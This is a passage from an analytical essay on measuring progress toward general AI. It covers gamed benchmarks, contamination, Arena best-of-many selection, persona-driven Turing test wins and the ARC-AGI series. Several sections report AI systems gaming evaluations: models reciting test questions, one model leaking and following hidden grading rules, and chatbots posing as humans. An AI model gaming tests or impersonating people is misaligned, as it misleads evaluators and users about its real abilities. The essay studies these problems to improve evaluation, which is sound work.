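Goertzel and Wigmore admit that they "haven't proved anything" and offer only qualitative arguments. They also conclude, conveniently, that developers of general AI shouldn't worry much about producing impressive results along the way. They insist that they would love a good measure of progress and aren't trying to avoid one. But anyone without results could use their hypothesis as an excuse, and outsiders may be unable to tell a project with eight of the ten components from one that will never work.

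In his replies to readers, Goertzel made the idea easier to test by predicting how systems would do on two kinds of test. If researchers average scores on many narrow tasks, he expects a collection of specialized programs to do at least as well as a general system until the general system is quite advanced. On a wide variety of tasks that nobody has announced in advance, he expects general systems to do very poorly at first, improve suddenly once the essential parts are working together, and then make steady progress. He called the sudden improvement the "AGI Sputnik Moment".

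Progress since then doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. GPT-5 scored only a little over half on the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, which suggests that a system can have many useful abilities while still far from complete. Language models have also replaced special-purpose programs in tasks such as translation and summarizing, where the hypothesis implies that an unfinished general system should do worse.

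Later progress in AI has also cast doubt on another of Goertzel's judgments. When a reader asked why the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing text, wasn't a good measure of progress, Goertzel replied that people would make small advances by improving the statistics in existing compression programs, which would bring them no closer to general intelligence. He may have been right about the contest, but training programs to predict text, which good compression depends on, has since produced the broadest AI systems that exist.

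Goertzel could answer that language models aren't unfinished general systems, since he regards them as a very broad kind of narrow AI. In that case their progress isn't evidence against his view, but it's hard to say what evidence would count against it. A fairer test of his view would require a system that everyone accepted as general. Its builders could remove two components at a time, measure how much worse it did at each task, and compare the reduced system with the best special-purpose programs.

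## What happened when fixed tests became targets

Goodhart's law predicts that a test's scores will become less informative once people prepare for it. Since 2014, AI developers have raised scores by exploiting the habits of human judges, training on the test questions, preparing for one kind of question, and publishing the best of many attempts. But AI systems also improved greatly over the same years, so a rising score doesn't prove that a test was gamed.

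### Persuading the judge

In June 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman took a Turing test at the Royal Society in London, posing as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Each of 30 judges spent five minutes exchanging typed messages with Goostman and a hidden person at the same time. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Goostman was the first program to pass, having convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, above the threshold of 30%.

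The 30% pass mark and the 33% result are both misleading. Turing predicted that machines would fool judges about 30% of the time by 2000, but as Aaronson's *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* points out, he never made that a pass mark. *Can machines think?*, by the organizers Warwick and Shah (2015), explains that the 33% covers ten of the 30 judges, who failed to identify Goostman as a machine. Four of those ten were unsure, so only six judges, or 20%, thought it was human.

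Warwick and Shah attribute Goostman's success partly to its character, its stock questions to the judges and its occasional spelling mistakes. It often changed the subject instead of answering. Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that winning a Turing test is mostly a matter of not answering the questions. Goostman's co-creator Vladimir Veselov said it was reasonable for a boy of Goostman's age not to know everything. When Aaronson asked an online version, possibly an older one, whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said it would have to think about it later. It also guessed that a camel has three legs. Veselov claimed "no scientific breakthrough".

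Much better chatbots have since taken a stricter version of the test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analyzed 1,023 games. In each, a judge chatted with a person and a machine for up to five minutes and then had to choose which was human. A judge guessing at random would choose the machine half the time.

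| System | Games in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s program | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Judges therefore chose the real person in only 27% of the games against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

This 73% isn't comparable with Goostman's 33%, because Goostman's judges could call both partners human or say they were unsure. Three judges rated Goostman more human than the person, 20 rated the person more human, and seven rated them the same. If those seven had been forced to choose and had split evenly, Goostman would have been picked as the human about 22% of the time. This rough estimate is about the same as ELIZA's rate.

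The persona was a set of instructions to act like a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, usually replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Like Goostman's age, it gave the machine an excuse for ignorance. Jones and Bergen had chosen it after an earlier study of five sets of instructions and seven models. They then tested it on new participants, so choosing the best one doesn't inflate the 73%.

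The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model any more capable. Jones and Bergen see little point in asking whether the model or the people who wrote its instructions deserve the credit, since developers could train a model to behave this way. Their view is reasonable if the question is whether a machine can pass for a person, but not if the score is supposed to measure intelligence. Jones and Bergen also argue that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person. But the judges made that comparison mostly on style. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. GPT-4.5 is far more capable than Goostman, but the evidence for that comes from outside this test.

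People also judge models on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that rankings based on such votes measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users.

In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the Arena's ranking. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did significantly worse when it joined the ranking.

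### Training on the questions

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that once a benchmark is public, it is hard to keep out of later training data, because people quickly copy it into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source programs. A model has to fix each bug, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact task wording for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both from only the task's ID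 number.

OpenAI also had experienced engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name missing from the task description. If solving those 82 problems required inside knowledge, a system without it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress.

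SWE-bench Verified is still online, but Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

Wrong answer keys also occur outside coding tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, had wrong or physically impossible official answers. A system that has memorized the answer key scores higher on such questions than one that reasons correctly.

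The clearest evidence of contamination comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examines four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the benchmark's next questions in order, with the correct answers, and reproduced a misspelling, "examble".

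The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every question it had recited as wrong:

| Base model | Share of a coding benchmark, HumanEval, recited | Original average | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

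ERNIE fell from first place to last. But this method probably exaggerates how much ERNIE gained, because a model that can recite a question might also have been able to solve it. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, ERNIE recited 80% of the test. Judging from the published scores, it got about 92% of those questions right, and about 86% of the ones it didn't recite. Either it can do most of the arithmetic without having seen the questions, or it had also seen the other questions and didn't happen to recite them. Finding out which would require testing it on new questions.

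Hidden grading rules can leak too. Terminal-Bench tests whether an AI agent can complete tasks on a computer, and the agent never sees the grading rules. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave the ranges that the hidden test checks for all four voices. When the model did the tasks normally, an automatic judge found signs of hidden rules in its work on 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for an earlier model, Kimi K3.

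A good music student might guess similar ranges, so the Bach example isn't conclusive. In a more convincing experiment described in the same paper, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted one of the hidden rules, and Kimi K3.1 still followed that rule. A model working from the instructions would have changed its answer.

Contamination can also change which model appears to be best. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, some of which had been resolved before the models' training data ended, so a model might remember what happened. Cloud models led local ones by 35.8% on the full set, but by only 8.9% on questions resolved after training. The models also ranked quite differently on the two sets.

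### Preparing for one kind of question

A developer can raise a model's score without seeing the test questions, for example by writing thousands of similar ones for it to train on or by training it to answer in the format the grader rewards. Removing the test questions from the training data would not prevent this.

Researchers can check for this kind of preparation by building a new version of the benchmark. Recht and colleagues did this in 2019 for ImageNet, an image recognition test. By 2024, the top models scored over 95% on GSM8K, which left little room to compare them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on new problems modelled on those in GSM8K. A model that does much worse on the new problems has probably learned something specific to the old ones.

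A recent test of this kind, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran it and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These large drops suggest that both models had benefited from familiarity with the originals, though the altered tasks may also be harder, which would explain some of the drop. Both models still kept about four-fifths of their scores, and Kimi stayed ahead.

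In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that training can double a score on one benchmark without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

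### Publishing the best of many attempts

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately on the Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

A company could gain from this even if all its versions were equally good. Every score includes some luck, because it depends on which people vote and what they ask. If $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the scores of $n$ equally good versions, then:

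$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, \dots, X_n)] > \mathbb{E}[X_i]$$

Because each score depends partly on luck, the best score among several versions will on average overstate that version's ability. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 27 scores will be about two standard errors too high.

To check this on LMArena itself, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference could be chance, because the scores' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. Even if so, a company exploits such chance differences when it picks the best of several scores. If LMArena's margins are the usual 95% ones, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

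LMArena puts the advantage from private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new users vote on the published model. LMArena is right that any advantage due to luck would fade this way. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest much larger gains, but these depend on an assumed spread between versions. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the gains, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

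However, if one of the 27 versions really is better at pleasing voters, it will keep its lead after new votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the site has helped a company find its best model. But the most popular version may not be the most capable, and a competitor that submitted a single version never had the chance to choose. Both sides also have an interest in the dispute, since several of the critics worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own ranking. LMArena promised to label some scores as provisional until they had enough new votes.

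### Easy questions, asked more than once

Even without private testing, a score can hide how often a system fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

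Arithmetic explains some of that fall. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure still matters to anyone relying on the system, because a person who can count the mugs in one picture can nearly always count them in a similar one.

Kelly and colleagues started a family from a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The questions were not a random sample of easy tasks, so the results can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They do show that the best models in late 2026 still had gaps that largely didn't show up in single-try scores, especially in vision, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

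### Telling gaming from progress

A model's score can rise because its builders prepared for the test, because the model became more capable, or both. To tell these apart, researchers need new questions and a comparison group that could not have prepared, such as people or a model trained before the benchmark existed.

Suppose a model scores 90% on the old questions and 75% on new ones, while the comparison group falls from 60% to 55%. The new questions are probably a little harder, which would explain about five points of the model's 15-point drop. The other ten points suggest that the model was prepared for the old questions. If it had dropped by only five points, its score on the old questions would probably be a fair measure of how well it handles questions of that kind. A comparison like this would make MaxxBench's results easier to interpret.

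Researchers can also check for gaming by comparing scores across benchmarks. General progress should raise scores on many benchmarks, while preparation for one test should raise scores on that test most. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses such comparisons to look for scores that become inflated after a benchmark's release. A mismatch doesn't prove gaming, though, since a model may have improved more at one real skill than at others.

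Several results suggest that the progress is real. The DeepSeek and Tencent base models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Hy3-preview, lost less than two points when *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every recited question wrong. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand long online discussions, found that models did not do systematically better on discussions from 2008 to 2018, which they may have seen in training, than on discussions from early 2026. The old and new discussions came from different websites, so the comparison isn't perfect, but widespread memorization should have produced some advantage on the older ones. Memorization can't explain new mathematical results, because nobody had written them down for a model to memorize. Kelly and colleagues mention, for example, that AI helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about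 the equations of fluid flow.

If a model's score barely drops on fresh questions, that shows only that it can do that kind of question. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* gave six leading models 85 unfamiliar visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which ranked near the top in reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. It may have earned its reasoning and coding scores without gaming the tests, but that ability did not carry over to these visual problems.

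## Tests with hidden tasks or a free judge

Gaming is much easier when builders know the tasks in advance, so the obvious repair is not to tell them.

### A judge who can ask anything

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argues for this fix in *General intelligence test*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He writes that if someone gave him the questions in advance, he could certainly "craft an algorithm that aces that test". But if a judge can raise any topic, there are far too many reasonable conversations for a narrow list of replies to cover.

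Armstrong defines a general intelligence as one that doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment. No algorithm can do well in every possible environment, because someone could always design an environment to penalize it, so he only requires a general intelligence to cope with most of them.

He wasn't sure that conversation was varied enough. He suspected that internet data and some clever algorithms might be enough for a machine to converse as well as a person, and language models later learned to converse in roughly this way. He therefore wanted judges to choose from the much wider range of real-world problems, reveal nothing about the test beforehand, and even change the rules or cheat. The judge can pick an ordinary problem, as long as they could have picked any other.

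Some readers objected that people would fail too. One asked how a human would cope in a world where whatever has happened before becomes less likely to happen again. Another pointed out that many people can't find a typo in an HTML file. Armstrong agreed that humans are stupid in many domains and concluded that general intelligence is a matter of degree. He admitted that his criteria were unfair to machines and that he couldn't think of a way to avoid both false passes and false fails. Risking false fails is reasonable in a test meant to confirm AGI, since a false pass does more harm. Examiners can reduce the unfairness by giving the same tasks to people and discarding any task that most people fail.

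A judge who is free to ask anything still has to choose questions that test the system. The judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests had this freedom, but most of them made small talk. A useful judge needs time, some knowledge of how AI systems fail, and a reason to look for failures.

### An unannounced job

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call center operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

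Ng argues that when the test set is fixed in advance, as in almost all benchmarks, teams end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly. He also wants to deflate companies' claims that they are close to AGI, and would be pleased if every system failed.

His test improves on Nilsson's in that the candidate learns the job during the test, so its builders can't do all the teaching beforehand. But the call center is a poor example, because companies already build AI specifically to answer customers' calls. Judges will tend to pick jobs they know and can easily score, and a company could prepare for a few hundred of those. It would be safer to draw the job at random from a long list, or to invent one that nobody has done.

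The AGI roadmap contains a quicker version of the same idea, in which a system has to learn video games that its developers don't know. Goertzel and Wigmore had already listed learning an arbitrary game, with or without written instructions, among the tests that some researchers expected narrow methods to pass. The number of tasks matters a great deal, and an examiner can set many small games because each takes far less of the examiner's time than several days of supervised work.

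### How much a run of passes can establish

Suppose a system fails a share $p$ of some kind of task, and an examiner draws $n$ of those tasks at random. The probability that the system passes all of them is:

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

A system that fails 3% of tasks would get through 100 of them without a mistake slightly less than 5% of the time. So 100 straight passes let us say with 95% confidence that a system fails fewer than about 3% of such tasks. At the same confidence level, ten straight passes support only a failure rate below 26%, and one pass supports a rate below 95%. A system could therefore pass Ng's test once even if it would fail most of the jobs the judge might have chosen.

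The calculation applies only to the kind of task the examiner sampled. If a robot makes coffee in 100 randomly chosen American homes, we learn a lot about how it would do in other American homes but nothing about whether it could pass a chemistry course.

Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare weaknesses. If a system fails one task in 1,000, an examiner who draws 100 at random has about a 90% chance of missing the weakness. A free judge who suspects where it lies might find it with the first question. But if the judge finds nothing, we can't estimate a failure rate from that result, because it depends on the judge's skill. A careful test would include random tasks and a free judge.

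Retries can spoil the result even if every task is new. A robot that succeeds in 90% of homes has a 35% chance of succeeding in ten homes in a row. If its makers run five such trials, the chance of at least one perfect run is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.9^{10})^5 \approx 88\%$$

They could then announce ten successes out of ten, although the robot would typically have failed in about five of the 50 homes. A team can prevent this by saying in advance how many trials it will run and then reporting all of them.

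### Puzzles that stay secret

The ARC-AGI series is the longest-running experiment with hidden tasks. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, with his theory of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, one before and one after a change. The solver must work out the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw on basic ideas like objects, counting and symmetry, so book learning should help little.

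ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series, publishes some puzzles for practice and withholds the rest. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set. The models run on their makers' computers, which have to receive the puzzles, so the secrecy depends partly on the companies' good behavior. For the final scores in its contests, ARC Prize uses a fully private set. Entrants hand over their programs, which run without internet access, so the puzzles never leave the organizers' control.

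ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved roughly a fifth of the hidden puzzles. Language models that answered immediately did badly, even as developers made them much larger, but models that reasoned at length before answering did far better. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% for about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 reached a similar score for about $12 a puzzle, largely because it made fewer parallel attempts at each one.

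ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules harder, often by combining several in one puzzle. People averaged about 60%, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people, while AI systems at the time scored in the low single digits. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best contest score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, when four teams passed 85%. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The commercial model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of the test and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

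Developers prepared for the format of the puzzles even though the puzzles themselves were secret. ARC puzzles reach a language model as grids of digits, in which each digit stands for a color. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, says that models used the correct colors even though no one had mentioned colors to them. The models had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training.

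Faisal mentions a model from the 2026 contest with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which its builders trained from scratch. It scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score, although the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. Leading language models are thousands of times larger, and this model can probably do little besides ARC puzzles. A narrow system can therefore solve a good share of puzzles that its builders have never seen, if they have seen similar ones.

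### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games, much as the roadmap suggested. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions and see what happens. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 55 are semi-private.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best sets the standard. The AI's score on a level is:

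$$s = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $h$ is the number of actions that person needed and $a$ is the number the AI needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight.

An ordinary person would not necessarily score 100%, even though people solved every game, because a perfect score requires matching the second-best of ten people on every level. An AI with a very low score may have solved some levels, but slowly. ARC Prize squares the ratio to discourage systems from trying every possible action until something works.

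The best scores on the semi-private games rose very quickly in 2026. These come from ARC Prize's ordinary setup, though it changed some details of that setup during the year:

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The cost per percentage point also fell. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% at a cost of more than $10,000. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098, or about $475 a game. When Astra reasoned less before each move, it scored only 38.6% and cost $48,090, because it needed many more moves. Astra often wrote out a game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. It used fewer actions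 than the median human on 96% of levels.

### What counts as the system

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In July, OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results from a harness that kept this reasoning and summarized older material when the record grew too long. With that harness, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

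The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's new score for Sol, 38.3%, with the official scores of 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. This comparison is probably unfair, because both official scores come from hidden games and OpenAI's appears to come from the public ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Sol's earlier score on the public games as 13.33%, and 38.3% is about three times that, which matches the increase stated in OpenAI's title. The change in settings clearly helped Sol a lot, but we can't conclude that Sol was better than Opus 5.

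ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard one carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" also preserves its reasoning. Faisal gives these results for December:

| Model | Standard | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
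| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The provider adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because human players remember their earlier thinking, and nobody would test a person's intelligence by making them forget it after each move. If so, part of the gap between 70% and 100% was a kind of false fail caused by the test's own software.

But a harness can also supply skill that the model lacks. ARC Prize and Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness. It scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Almost all of the skill came from the builders, and only the unfamiliar game revealed this. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark, but he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format. This distinction seems sensible.

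Some harnesses are harder to classify. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has a model write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. It scored about 99% on the public games using Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The method is general, but the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result, so the figure benefits from retries. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another harness at 100% on the public games for $2,986. These results may not carry over to the hidden games. ARC Prize (2026) mentions a prize-winning entrant who found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

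### Hidden tasks of a familiar kind

Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize attributed its jump in score to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests another possible cause, that Anthropic trained the model on similar games, which it could have done without seeing any of the hidden ones.

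Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, Witness, offers some evidence. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Fable 5, although it had clearly beaten Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, so it had probably encountered similar games before. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used, and Witness is only one person's benchmark.

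Armstrong's argument explains why this can happen. ARC Prize hides the individual games, but everyone knows they will be small grid games with a few permitted actions, so the examiner is only partly free. Even a perfect score on 55 hidden games would support only the claim that a system fails less than about 5% of the time, and only on games of that kind.

ARC Prize responds by changing the kind of task, and it has had to do so more and more often. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a system passed 85%, ARC-AGI-2 less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months, if we count GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the provider adapter. AI is improving faster, and developers have also become quicker to prepare for ARC's tests. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

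Over time, the designers act as a free judge. Once systems master one kind of task, the designers look for another that is easy for people but hard for machines. If they searched thoroughly and could no longer find any, that would be better evidence of general intelligence than a perfect score on any one version of the test.

Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require genuinely new ideas. This might change what the series measures. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Many people go a long time without such an idea. If ordinary people can't do the new tasks, an AI that fails them might still match most people.

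### Who decides the mix of tasks

A more ambitious way to avoid favoring one kind of task is to include every kind, as Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence does. It covers every environment a computer could simulate and weights the agent's expected reward in each by $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They consider following this principle intelligent, so they want a test that rewards it.

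No program can compute $K$ for every environment. If one could, we could write a second program that uses it to search for an environment with a $K$ of more than a million bits, and then runs that environment. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, but it would produce an environment that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can produce. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist. We also can't find $K$ by running all the short programs, because some never finish and we can't always tell which.

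For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing $K$ with a measure by Leonid Levin that also counts how long a program takes to run. Researchers can compute Levin's measure, and the C-Test, an earlier test of sequence puzzles, used it.

The choice of weights would still largely decide which system won. Suppose one agent earns the full reward of 1 in a single environment with a 10-bit program, and another does so in 100 environments with 20-bit programs. The first scores $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. The second scores $100 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.0001. The first agent wins by a factor of about ten, even though the second can do 100 things that are only slightly more complex. If all the environments counted equally, the second agent would win by 100 to 1.

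Program length also depends on the programming language. If a language has a built-in command for setting up a chessboard, chess needs a shorter program and so gets more weight. Legg and Hutter point out that examiners can deliberately favor knowledge of the world by measuring complexity relative to background information such as Wikipedia. Without a change like that, a stranger's kitchen would get almost no weight, because simulating one takes an enormous program. When a reader suggested in 2011 that a machine could generate lots of tests, Goertzel replied that different AGIs would score best depending on how the examiners weighted the tests.

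*A Definition of AGI* uses a simpler rule and gives each of its ten cognitive domains 10 points. It specifies the kinds of task in each domain rather than a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can write new ones. The two models it scored in 2025 are now old, but their results show how uneven a profile can be:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
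| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total doesn't show that GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which a system needs to learn a job over several weeks. The same model would get 32% if storage counted for half of the score and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, or 76% if mathematics counted for half instead.

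A critic of the scale objects to how it treats aids. The scale doesn't let a model make up for poor memory with an external search tool, because that would hide a weakness. But it does let a model reason in writing before it answers, which could equally be described as using verbal skill to make up for weak logic. The critic also doubts that every general intelligence would be a single unit like a human mind. A system might have several parts that are intelligent only when they work together, and it would fail if examiners switched some of them off. The objection is good, and it resembles the dispute over harnesses. Chollet's rule would help here too, since a search tool that a model always has, and that nobody built for the test, is arguably part of the system.

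### Watching a system learn

Richard Loosemore proposed examining a system's history of learning, which would avoid some of these difficulties. He called the idea a gut feeling and saw little he could do to make it more rigorous. Goertzel objected that a team could fake the history.

This trick works only if the team knows which skill the examiner will watch. The examiner could freeze the system, choose an unfamiliar skill, and record every attempt from the first one onward. A team can't easily fake a record of learning a newly invented game. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this method because it counts a player's actions from its first encounter with a game. The training period in Ng's test would do something similar for a job.

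It's much harder to check what a system practiced before the examiner arrived. Opus 5 may have needed few moves because it learns quickly or because it had already played thousands of similar games, and only someone with Anthropic's training records could tell which. Armstrong thought we could be sure a system was general only if it had developed its skills without added special-purpose modules. One reader objected that people rely on dedicated brain machinery for vision and movement, and we still consider them generally intelligent. The reader is right that such modules don't disqualify a system, but they are a good reason for an examiner to choose tasks the modules can't help with.

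## Judging by the systems an AI designs and the science it does

Even a hidden test has answers that somebody wrote beforehand, and developers can train a system on similar tasks. Open-ended tasks might prevent this because nobody knows their answers in advance. Examples include proving a conjecture, designing a better computer chip and finding out how a disease spreads.

### Why an unanswered question is harder to fake

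If a conjecture has no known proof, an AI's training data can't contain one, unless an old paper has a proof that nobody noticed. The AI's builder can't put the proof in a lookup table either, so the conjecture still works as a test even if it has been public for a century.

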